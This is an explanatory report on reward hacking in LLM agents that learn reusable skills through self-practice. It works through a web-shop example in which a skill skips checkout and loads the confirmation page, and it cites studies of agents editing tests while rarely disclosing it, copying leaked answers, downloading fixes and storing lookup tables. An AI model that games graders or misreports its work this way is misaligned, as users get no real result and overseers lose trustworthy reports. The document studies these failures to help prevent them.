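# Reward hacking in LLM agents that learn skills through unverified self-practice

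## How agents practise tasks and store skills

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the state of its environment (a website, a game, a robot's cameras), picks an action, sees the result and picks again. By default it keeps nothing from one task to the next, so an agent that worked out how to book a flight on Monday has to work it out again on Tuesday. Since 2023 researchers have built agents that save the procedures that worked and load them on later tasks. Each saved procedure is called a skill, and the collection is a skill library. The idea has spread fast. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time and on related topics, up to the end of May 2026, and 103 of them date from 2026.

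Many of these agents learn skills through self-practice. They attempt tasks, often ones they chose themselves, and save the procedures judged successful. If those judgments are systematically wrong, an agent can save a procedure that passes as successful without completing the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

### Environment, trajectory and grader

Suppose a company wants an agent that can buy things in its web shop. Practice purchases on the live site would cost money, so the engineers give the agent a copy of the shop, which serves as the environment. A task is an instruction such as "order one blue kettle to this address". A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every page the agent saw, every click it made and how the attempt ended. The engineers also write a grader, a small program that returns a success signal of 1 if the last page in the browser is the order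 confirmation page and 0 otherwise.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent practise on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of real websites, including a shop. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as τ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₙ, aₙ, rₙ), where o is the agent's observation at each step, a its action and r its reward. It then gives the whole trajectory a binary score, r(τ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The system turns successful trajectories into strategies worth repeating and failed ones into warnings.

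### What a saved skill looks like

A skill can be plain text. In one open format, Agent Skills, a skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md, with a name, a description and instructions. Scripts can sit next to it. An honest skill for the web shop might read:

```
---
name: place-order
description: Buy a product in the web shop.
---
1. Search for the product and open its page.
2. Add it to the basket and go to the checkout.
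3. Fill in the address and card details, then press Pay.
4. Stop when the confirmation page appears.
```

The same skill can be code, here a Python function that drives a browser:

```python
async def place_order(page, product, address, card):
    """Buy a product in the web shop."""
    await search_and_open(page, product)
    await add_to_basket(page)
    await fill_checkout(page, address, card)
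    await press_pay(page)
    await wait_for_confirmation(page)
```

Real skills are not much longer. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes a skill from an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The skill checks the player's inventory for a log, fetches one if there is none, and turns it into planks. A skill from SkillWeaver fills in the search form of a drug-information site, and its opening comment briefly records earlier runs, including failed ones.

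Whether skills are stored as text or code can matter a good deal. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the code from a robot agent's skills and kept the text. Success on the first attempt fell from 67.5% to 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but changed by at most 2.5 percentage points for the three other models tested.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), a general definition that covers both forms. C is the condition under which the skill applies (e.g. the task asks for a purchase), π is the policy, meaning the steps to carry out, and T is the condition for stopping (e.g. the confirmation page appears). R is the interface, meaning the name and arguments by which an agent calls the skill. A tool can have the same interface, but Li distinguishes the two by who maintains them. A function that engineers supply is a tool, and the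 same function is a skill if the agent proposed it and revises it from its own trajectories.

An agent that reuses a skill usually gets no record of how the skill was made. *Work2Skill* (2026), for example, includes instructions for turning recordings of computer use into skills. The agent that later runs one of these skills receives its folder but not the recording, so it can read the procedure but has no direct way to see how the original success came about.

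### One round of practice

Systems differ in the details, but a round of practice usually goes like this:

1. Choose a task. A person, a benchmark or a language model supplies it.
2. Attempt it. The agent acts until it finishes or runs out of steps, and the system records the trajectory.
3. Judge the attempt. The grader turns the trajectory, or just the final state, into a success signal.
4. Write or edit a skill. A language model, often the one that made the attempt, turns the trajectory into a general procedure, with a placeholder where "blue kettle" stood.
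5. Store it. The system files the skill under its description, often as an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together.
6. Retrieve it later. When a new task arrives, the system looks for skills whose descriptions resemble it and adds them to what the model reads.

One formula covers the change in the library:

Lₜ₊₁ = E(Lₜ, xₜ, τₜ)

Lₜ is the library at the start of round t, xₜ is the set of tasks in that round, and τₜ is the set of trajectories they produced, including the grader's verdicts. The editor, E, consists of the model that drafts skills, its prompt, and any rule for accepting, merging or deleting them. It produces Lₜ₊₁, the library for the start of the next round. The agent reads from the library when it acts, so each round also affects the trajectories of later rounds.

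The editor in *SkillAny* (2026), a system for web agents, only adds skills: Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∪ ΔSᵢ, where ΔSᵢ is the set of new skills from task i. Li allows ten kinds of edit, including merging, splitting and removing skills.

The formula has no term for whether the agent really did the task, and the editor works only from the trajectory and the verdict. *SkillAny* has a separate symbol, yᵢ, for the true outcome, but uses it only to score the system from outside. The library grows from trajectories that an evaluator has assessed, so its contents depend on the evaluator's verdict even when that verdict differs from yᵢ.

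### Voyager

This form of the loop goes back to Voyager, which the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) credits with setting the pattern. In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes tasks from a prompt containing a broad goal (discover as many different things as possible), the player's inventory and surroundings, and lists of tasks already completed or failed. Given a second prompt, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program runs in the game, and any error messages go back to GPT-4 for another try.

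In Voyager, a separate instance of GPT-4, called the critic, decides whether the agent has completed a task. It reads the task and the player's state after the attempt, then returns true or false with some advice. If the agent succeeds within four tries, the system stores the program in the skill library under a description written by GPT-3.5. Otherwise, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant skills. Voyager never trains the model. A language model both sets the tasks and judges the attempts. Li's survey lists Voyager's check as a unit test, but Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode calls the critic.

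The critic is given the player's final state and has to infer what happened earlier. In one worked example in its prompt, a zombie counts as killed because there is rotten flesh in the inventory. That inference is reasonable, but a Minecraft player can also find rotten flesh in a chest. The task proposer's prompt rules out tasks the critic can't check, such as placing torches, which would need a view of the screen to verify.

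Wang and colleagues report that Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents they compared it with. Without the critic the number of items dropped by 73%. So the agent does far better with a judge than without one, but this doesn't tell us how often the judge is right, and the authors note that it sometimes errs. (Their example is a missed success, where the critic fails to recognise spider string as proof of a dead spider.)

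Voyager's skill library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve attempts at four new tasks without the library and succeeded in four of twelve with it.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

SkillWeaver applied the loop to websites. A language model looks at a site and proposes short tasks, such as finding a product's customer reviews, and the agent tries them. A prompted language model then grades each attempt using the task description, the actions, the screenshots and any visible changes to the site. If it judges the attempt a success, the model writes a Python function from the trajectory and the system tests it. If the function needs arguments, the model also generates the test values.

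After 160 rounds of practice on each site, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. With the same library, the weaker GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. These scores are decent evidence that the library helps, because they come from WebArena's own automatic checks rather than the grader used during practice. But they are averages over many tasks, so they could rise even if some skills in the library are bad.

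*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer. Here too a model proposes the practice goals, favouring kinds of action that the library doesn't yet cover, such as sorting or formatting. Another component reads each trajectory and decides whether to add a skill or change an existing one. The authors built the system because they think earlier ones put too much weight on success. A successful run may depend on a temporary or unsafe state of the environment, and a skill written from that run can depend on it too. The skills therefore also store lessons from failures and conditions under which the agent should hold back.

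People, rather than the agent, can choose the practice tasks. In RoboSkill, the robot system that Xie and colleagues describe, people set ten tasks in simulation and twelve on a real robot arm. In the experiments, the simulator determines whether an attempt succeeded, and a volunteer judges this on the real arm. The agent still decides what goes into a skill. At the end of a session, it reviews its own records and writes a package of text, code and notes on failures. On a later task, it chooses up to three packages to load.

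GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, solved 72.5% of simulated tasks on the first attempt without skills and 97.5% with them. Both figures come from starting conditions that were not used to write the skills. On the real robot arm, skills raised its overall success rate from 85.8% to 94.2%. Success fell on one task, pulling a string out of a needle, from seven trials in ten to five, but with so few trials the drop may be noise.

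### Learning in files and learning in weights

All the systems described so far, except SkillRL, store what they learn in files and leave the model unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from changes to the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control code. Scaffold changes are typically quicker to make and easier to undo. An engineer who distrusts a skill file can read it and delete it, but a skill stored in the weights can't be read or deleted this way.

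Some systems both store skills and train the model. SkillRL takes its tasks from benchmarks such as ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and uses the environment's own pass-or-fail reward to determine success. OpenAI's o3 writes skills from the trajectories, and reinforcement learning then trains a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, to use those skills. The trained model scored 89.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for the same training method without a skill library.

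In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) run the agent through chains of similar tasks, so that a skill from one task is available on the next. They add a reward tied to the skills to the reward for the outcome.

Mixed systems are harder to clean up. If training rewards the model for acting on a bad skill, the model may keep the habit after the skill file is deleted. Li makes a related point about distilling a skill library into weights, which "can compress mistakes as well as discoveries".

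### Degrees of verification

Between "the agent says it worked" and "it worked" there is room for many kinds of check. In the web shop they might look like this:

| What checks the skill | In the web shop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The editor saves whatever the agent writes |
| The agent itself | The agent rereads its trajectory and concludes that it placed the order |
| Another model | A second language model looks at the screenshots and gives a verdict |
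| A fixed test | The program finds the confirmation page and returns 1 |
| An independent outside check | Someone searches the shop's order records for a paid kettle |

In this report, a skill is unverified if the system accepted it without a check independent of both the agent and the success signal it practised against. A skill that nothing checked, or that only the agent checked, is always unverified. A check by a second model or a fixed test counts only if it is independent of the practice signal, which is the critic in Voyager, the grading model in SkillWeaver and the environment's reward in SkillRL. Passing the same check a second time adds very little assurance. An unverified skill can still work well, and many of Voyager's are obviously fine to anyone who reads the code.

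Real systems don't always fit one row. Voyager's critic is a separate instance of the model that wrote the program, so it falls between self-checking and a check by another model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ASPIRE, a robot system that saves a repair only after a fresh agent has reproduced its success on the original task. That should filter out repairs that succeeded by chance, but it would not filter out a repair that relies on a bug in the original task, because the fresh agent is tested with the same bug present.

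Other systems get closer to the last row. Agent S4, an example in *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), chooses which version of its code to deploy by performance on validation tasks that the agent building it cannot see. Teach and Grow, which *Towards Agentic Robots* covers, admits a skill only if it passes an outcome test on held-out states, which are situations not used in practice. Both systems separate the agent from the check, but whether the check is also independent of the success signal depends on how they grade the hidden cases. In the web shop example, hidden purchase tasks would not help much if the same program graded them.

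### A shortcut in the web shop

Suppose the payment form in the copied shop rejects the agent's card. The agent has seen the address of the confirmation page in earlier attempts, so it tries opening that page directly. The live shop would refuse because there is no order to confirm, but the engineers didn't build that refusal into the copy, so the page loads. The grader checks the last page in the browser and returns 1.

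The editor now has a trajectory marked as a success, and a much shorter one than any before it. It rewrites the skill:

```python
async def place_order(page, product, address, card):
    """Buy a product in the web shop."""
    await page.goto(SHOP + "/order-confirmed")
```

The new skill has the same name, arguments and description as the old one. Tests with a different product or address still pass because the function ignores both. By the grader's measures, the new skill is better because it never fails and finishes in one step.

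A stricter editor might have rejected the shortcut. The *Work2Skill* instructions, for example, require the agent to change things only through an application's visible controls, which would rule out skipping the checkout form. Even without such a rule, the shortcut leaves a later customer without a kettle only if an agent finds it, the editor stores it, and a later agent retrieves and follows it. An agent might find the shortcut but never save it, or save it and then load a different skill that completes the next purchase properly.

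## What makes a learned skill an exploit

The one-line version of `place_order` gets a perfect score from the grader but never buys anything. Almost everyone would call this an exploit. Many other skills are harder to classify, and researchers define reward hacking in different ways.

### Proxy reward and true reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking, which uses two reward functions. The true reward represents what people want from the task, and the proxy reward is what they actually measure. In the web shop, the true reward is 1 if there is a paid order for the right kettle, and the proxy reward is the grader's success signal.

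A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose an agent using the original skill buys the kettle in nine practice runs out of ten. Replacing that skill with the one-line version raises the proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.

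Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house. Its owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Under this proxy reward, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the problem disappears, because cleaning the kitchen alone is never worth more to the owner than cleaning one of the rewarded rooms.

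That second result depends on the robot having few options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can follow any policy, including ones that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. By this standard, almost all graders, including good ones, are hackable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) object that the condition is too strict to be useful. They start from a base policy, meaning an ordinary way of behaving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

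For a skill library, the natural base policy is the agent without the library. If that agent buys the right kettle six times in ten and the agent with the one-line skill never does, the threshold shows that the library has made the agent worse. But one bad skill among fifty good ones could easily leave the average above the baseline, so the threshold works better for judging a whole library than a single skill.

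Both definitions come from reinforcement learning, where rewards change the policy itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes this process from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task described in its instructions. Either can happen without the other. Training can reward flattery when there is no task to cheat on, and a model can cheat even if its training never rewarded cheating.

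Self-practice falls between the two, because the model's weights may never change but the success signal still determines which procedures stay in the library. A later agent that loads one of these procedures may just be following instructions rather than gaming anything.

### Repair the flaw and run the skill again

A saved skill is an exploit if it obtains the success signal in practice but would stop obtaining it if someone removed a quirk in the environment or repaired the grader. This test assumes that the skill and the task stay the same.

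In the web shop, the engineers could stop the copied confirmation page from loading without an order, or leave the page unchanged and have the grader check the shop's records for a paid order. After either repair, the one-line skill fails, but the longer skill still passes, provided the payment form accepts the card.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) label individual model responses in this way. They trained language models on maths and coding problems with planted loopholes. In one maths version, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and one model reached an answer of 115,200 but submitted −115,200.

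A response counts as a hack if it earns the reward with the loophole in place and fails without it. To test the negative-number loophole, the researchers regraded the same response with a sound checker. For the leaked-answer loophole, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and reran the model. This is stricter than deleting the leaked answer, because a model that copies it will now give the wrong answer.

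*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with logic puzzles. The model sees a set of trains and has to write a rule for which ones go east. A genuine rule might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. A shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name. The ordinary checker accepts both, since both give the right labels. The researchers then rename every train and car but keep the colours the same, so the list fails while the genuine rule still works. This test requires only the model's output, not evidence of its reasoning.

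A skill can also depend on a flaw in only one respect. Suppose a skill tries the confirmation page first and fills in the form only if that page doesn't load. In the copied shop it scores 1 and buys nothing, while on the live site it buys the kettle. Repairing the page leaves its score unchanged, but repairing the grader lowers it to 0. The skill is exploitative by the definition above because its practice score depends on the weak grader, even though it would satisfy a real customer. Engineers who test only one of the repairs could miss this.

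A weakness of the counterfactual is that almost any skill fails if you change enough. Even the legitimate skill fails if you delete the Pay button. A change counts as a repair only if it brings practice closer to the intended task, so someone has to know what that task is. Most of the hard cases below depend on what the intended task is.

### Flawed signals and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, sorts reward hacking by where the flaw lies. Sometimes the reward signal is wrong, and the agent scores well without doing what the scoring rules were meant to reward. Designers usually fix this by changing what earns reward. In other cases the scoring is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent skip the challenge, so the designers have to fix the environment.

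Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between environments and reward signals "necessarily fuzzy". For example, agents being trained to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues file this case under environments because the researchers training the agents fixed it by changing where that area ended. They would have filed it under reward signals if the researchers had penalised the agents for the handover instead.

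In another case, a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues admit the case could have gone in either group.

The web shop is ambiguous in the same way, because the shortcut depends on both an environment flaw (the missing refusal) and a signal flaw (the inadequate check on the last page). Other classifications have the same problem. Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming a reward and tampering with the process that produces it "somewhat imprecise". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), puts manipulating a judge at the evaluator level and rewriting tests at the environment level, although in a coding task the tests are the evaluator.

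The division is still useful for deciding what to repair. If the engineers fix only the confirmation page, the grader will still reward an agent that finds another way to reach it. If they fix only the grader, the odd page remains in the copied shop, but opening it no longer earns a reward.

### What an exploitative skill is not

Four other kinds of skill are easy to confuse with exploits. The table compares them in the web shop.

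| Saved skill | What it does in the copied shop | After repairs to the page and the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Opens the confirmation page directly | Fails |
| Honest mistake about success | Never submits the form, but the grader once read a page left over from an earlier run | Fails, as most reruns did before the repairs |
| Overfitted skill | Clicks the third search result, which was always the kettle | Still buys the kettle, but buys the wrong thing when asked for a lamp |
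| Harmful skill | Posts fake reviews, as its instructions asked | Still posts them |
| Legitimate discovery | Uses a link that puts a product straight into the basket | Still buys the kettle |

A mistaken judgment that a task succeeded is an exploit only if the mistake repeats. Voyager's critic would make a single error if it credited an agent with killing a zombie because the agent was already carrying rotten flesh. A saved skill that fetches rotten flesh from a chest whenever the task is to kill a zombie would cause the same error every time. That skill would be an exploit even if the agent mistook this for completing the task.

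Skill overfitting means that a skill gains more on its practice tasks than on held-out tasks of the same kind. An overfitted skill can still complete its task legitimately. For example, the skill that clicks the third result does buy kettles. The one-line exploit doesn't overfit by this measure, because it works for every product and address as long as the copied shop and its grader stay the same. New shopping tasks therefore won't expose it. Some skills are both overfitted and exploits, such as the list of train names that Helff and colleagues describe, which is tied to the practice examples and passes only because the checker is weak.

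A harmful skill that does what was asked has a true reward as high as its proxy reward, at least as judged by whoever set the task. A skill that writes fake reviews harms shoppers, but its success doesn't depend on a bug. A harmful skill can be an exploit if it violates an unstated condition of the task. Suppose a skill buys the requested kettle but also sends the card number to a stranger. The engineers would surely call that a failure, so a grader that ignores the leak is flawed. The skill exploits that flaw if it needs the leak to succeed. If the leak adds nothing to the score, the skill is dangerous but not an exploit in the sense used here.

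Surprise is a poor guide to whether something is a discovery. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move broke a convention but no rule, and it helped win a real game. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put such moves at one end of a spectrum and undesirable tricks at the other, and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. The counterfactual helps with clear cases like Move 37, where there was nothing in the game to repair, but it helps little when people disagree about the rules.

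### Hard cases

Suppose an agent playing a video game learns to pass through a wall that the developers meant to be solid. This is an exploit if the task is to play the game as designed, but not if the task is to finish as fast as possible under speedrunning rules that allow glitches. In the second case, a patch that broke the skill would change the task rather than repair it. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that if a game serves only to test how well an algorithm learns, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole.

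SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real software bugs, and its copies of the repositories sometimes included later changes in their history. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention that Claude Sonnet 4 and similar agents looked ahead to those changes and found the solution. A developer with a new bug has no later changes to consult, so it is fair for the benchmark to hide them, and a skill that needs them is exploitative. But searching the history is normal engineering practice. If someone has already fixed the bug on another branch, the team may want the agent to copy that fix.

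Studies also differ on which files an agent may read. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hide solution files among the files available to game-playing agents and count any read of one as a hack. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) lets coding agents read the test files but counts a run as a hack if the agent edits those files or its code returns stored answers instead of computing them.

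The rule about stored answers has exceptions. The prompt for Gomez's judge model states that returning precomputed answers "may be valid optimization". A table of delivery charges is a complete solution if it covers every country the shop serves, but it will fail on the first new country if it covers only the test cases. Stored prices are trickier. A skill that remembers the kettle's price may work throughout practice, because prices in the copied shop never change, and then quote an old price to a customer. The fixed prices are the quirk the skill depends on, and varying them would reveal that dependence.

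The last case is an undocumented interface that also exists in production. Suppose the shop's server accepts orders at an address that no manual mentions, and the live shop has the same address. A skill that uses it gets the customer a kettle, so testing on the live site would show no problem. If the interface charges the card and runs the usual checks, the skill looks like a legitimate discovery, though a fragile one. If it skips the fraud check, the skill is exploitative even though it transfers perfectly, because it relies on something the company would not allow. The definition of an exploit therefore can't depend only on whether the skill works in production. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example, in which the designer of a traffic-routing task may never have considered that the real infrastructure has security holes an agent could use.

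### Does the agent have to know?

Some people think "reward hacking" should refer only to knowingly breaking the rules, because an agent that misunderstands a task may only need clearer instructions, while one that understands it and cheats anyway has a different problem. The evaluation group METR reports evidence of knowing cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models that cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users didn't want this, and they rejected cheating strategies when asked about them.

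Roth and colleagues give the example of a child playing Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A child who has just heard the rules may still do it by accident. The researchers planted a bug that lets agents make the same illegal move. They argue that the hacks in their benchmark are mostly deliberate, partly because some models restated the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. They also found that once a model had hacked in a series of Wordle games, it almost always hacked again. The restated rules are fairly convincing evidence of intent, but the repetition is weaker evidence, because a model that wrongly thought the trick was allowed would repeat it too. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident.

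If the definition required awareness, what counted as an exploit would also depend on how awareness was measured. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method in 59.3% of 681 hacking runs, but showed at least some sign of awareness in 92.4%.

The alternative is to look only at behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines a hack as a high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that cheating invalidates an evaluation result because the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a judge prompted to ignore the model's account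 of itself and look at what the response does.

A model's account of what it did is often missing or misleading. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found models whose written reasoning looked sound even though the answer came from a planted hint. In Gomez's study, agents edited test files in 95 runs but disclosed the edit in their submitted answer in only three of them.

The case for disregarding intent is even stronger for saved skills, because the file contains a procedure but not the agent's reasons for writing it. The one-line `place_order` fails the customer in the same way whether the agent that wrote it was cheating, confused or trying to be efficient. An agent that loads it later will probably have no indication that anything is wrong.

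The main objection to a behavioural definition is that it also covers innocent shortcuts, and Gomez's results show that this can happen on a large scale. Her coding problems had faulty checkers, which rejected some valid solutions or contained wrong test data. The problems come from *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that includes some with expected output so arbitrary that an agent can hardly pass without editing the tests or copying the answers. Gomez counted every edit to a test file as a hack. Of the 95 runs with edits, 70 produced solutions that passed independent checks. In 10, the altered tests passed a wrong solution. In the other 15, either the solution was wrong and didn't pass, or Gomez could not classify the run.

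Gomez defends the rule because researchers can set it in advance and apply it without arguing over which solutions are correct, and because it matches a policy that forbids editing tests whatever the result. Those are decent reasons to use it in a study of rule-breaking, but it is too broad for deciding whether a saved solution works. The 70 correct solutions would still succeed if a sound checker replaced the faulty one, so the counterfactual definition doesn't class them as exploits. That definition requires a sound checker, which takes work. Gomez had two models write validators from the problem statements alone, and they had no genuine disagreements about the rules across 424 disputed runs.

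Whether the skill is an exploit also depends on what the editor saves from such a run. The skill is fine if the editor saves the correct algorithm, but if it saves "when a test fails, edit the test", the skill will let wrong solutions pass on later tasks. It is an exploit wherever its success depends on those edits.

Some innocent shortcuts will still count as exploits under the counterfactual test. That seems right to me for maintenance purposes, because the label applies to the skill file and does not imply wrongdoing by the agent.

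A skill that fails on the live site should come out of the library however it got there. Intent still matters for predicting whether the agent will look for another loophole once this one is closed. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair failing computer systems, separates some of these questions by scoring suspicious attempts, clear exploits and exploits that earned the reward in different tiers.

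A behavioural definition still depends on the intent of the people who set the task. The Wordle prompt that Roth and colleagues use gives the rules of the game and doesn't forbid reading other files. Before engineers can repair a practice environment, they have to decide whether a shortcut like reading those files was allowed, and they may not have thought about it until an agent used it.

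## Why practice without outside checks can favour exploits

A skill library can fill up with exploits even if the agent that builds it has no preference for them. The argument has four premises:

1. Practice environments contain flaws that an agent can exploit.
2. Agents sometimes find and use these flaws.
3. The success signal cannot tell an exploit from a solution.
4. The system reuses the successes it has stored.

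If all four conditions hold, an exploit is added to the library just as an honest solution would be, and it carries over into later tasks. Even infrequent exploits can matter, because their effect depends on how often agents exploit compared with how often they succeed honestly, and honest success can be rare on hard tasks.

Most of the available measurements come from reinforcement learning, where success changes a model's weights instead of adding a file to a skill library. Both processes keep behaviour that the grader rewards, so the measurements are good evidence about environments, agents and graders, but weaker evidence about how agents reuse saved skills.

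### Flaws in practice environments

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough search for such flaws. The researchers trained a model to work in teams, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Training used 147 environments, including software projects, games and trading simulations, which the researchers audited beforehand. Once training began, they reviewed its records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time.

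They found that 60 environments leaked some form of the reference, the material a grader checks work against, such as the correct answer, a marking scheme or the names of hidden tests. The leak usually came through feedback. In SWE-rebench V2, a set of software-repair tasks, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests and their results. Other environments exposed the reference in error messages.

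The table gives the number of environments in which the team fixed each kind of flaw. Some environments had several.

| Flaw | Example | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback names the hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | A program that always reports an error earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A server meant to be written in Rust just starts one written in Python | 15 |
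| Recoverable solution | The project's version history contains the fix | 14 |
| Badly designed reward | Reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup table | The program stores the outputs for the public test cases | 2 |

A leak does not necessarily lead to an exploit. The count of 60 includes leaks that may give away very little, such as the name of a hidden test, as well as leaked answers, which give away everything. Even so, about two in five environments had a leak that survived the first audit, and some of the leaky environments were available for other researchers to download. A team that never looks through its training records would probably miss most of these flaws. The premise seems safe for any large collection of practice tasks, though a small environment with a careful grader may have no useful flaw.

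### How agents find them

Some of these flaws take little ingenuity to find. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, the task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, about 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

Other exploits took real work. In one environment, the task was to write a C compiler, which was graded on test programs the agent could read. The machine also had gcc, a finished compiler, because the task needed it for other steps. An agent ran gcc on the test programs and saved the results in a table. As a defence against this, the environment graded the compiler again on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. The agent's table ignored these differences, so it matched all 518 altered copies and scored 1,247, compared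 with 289 for the best honest compiler. Deeper changes to the programs, such as extra brackets and rewritten constants, made the table miss 98.6% of the time.

Blocking one exploit often led agents to another. In OpenSWE, another set of repair tasks, the team removed later fixes from the version history. Agents in 24 of 66 sessions then downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour. They trained one model on several kinds of task at once, including CodeWorld, where the agent reads a product description and adds the feature it describes to an existing program. In some tasks, a finished version of the feature was still on the machine, for example in a folder left over from an earlier build. Models found these copies and moved the code into the program.

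### Why keeping successes concentrates exploits

A CodeWorld attempt earns a reward only if the program passes every required test. Copied code passes because it is the real implementation. Better tests of the program's behaviour would not catch the copying, because they don't measure where the code came from. A skill for finding leftover copies would fail on a feature that nobody has written yet.

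In one early training run, exploits made up 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories but 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Keeping only the rewarded trajectories from this run would therefore more than triple the share of exploits.

The two percentages also limit how many attempts could have earned a reward. Let R be the share of all trajectories that did. Rewarded exploits then make up 0.4284 × R of all trajectories, and this can't exceed the share of exploits overall:

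0.4284 × R ≤ 0.1233, so R ≤ 0.288

At most 28.8% of trajectories earned a reward, and the true figure is lower if some exploits failed. If R is the share of all trajectories that earned a reward, the same percentages imply that exploiting trajectories earned one at a rate of 0.4284R / 0.1233, or about 3.47R, and the others at 0.5716R / 0.8767, or about 0.65R. An exploiting trajectory was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as a non-exploiting one, whatever the value of R.

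This is a single run, and the researchers later removed the leaks they had identified. But Zarov and colleagues found that scores were even more concentrated in OpenSWE, where the 24 sessions that downloaded from GitHub averaged 0.58 and the other 42 averaged 0.05. Just over a third of the sessions therefore earned about 87% of the total score. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

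A model's success signal can keep improving while the model gets much worse at the real task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on programming problems with deliberately weak tests. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The researchers also ran a complete set of tests but did not use the results in the reward. The pass rate on the weak tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

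Language-model judges can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues used one to help grade office tasks, such as managing email and calendars. One trajectory earned full reward even though the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over its 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office trajectory in the batch contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed. The grader had rewarded sloppy work rather than a clever exploit.

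Some skill-writing agents have no separate judge. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) includes a baseline agent prompted to design its own test cases, run them and grade the results. Any error in the agent's understanding of the task can then affect both the skill and its tests.

### The arithmetic of selection

An invented example shows why difficulty matters. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 practice attempts and saves a skill after every success. It finds an exploit on 5% of attempts, and the grader accepts every exploit.

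| Practice tasks | Honest successes | Exploits saved | Exploits as a share of saved successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, 30% honest success | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| Hard, 3% honest success | 30 | 50 | 62.5% |
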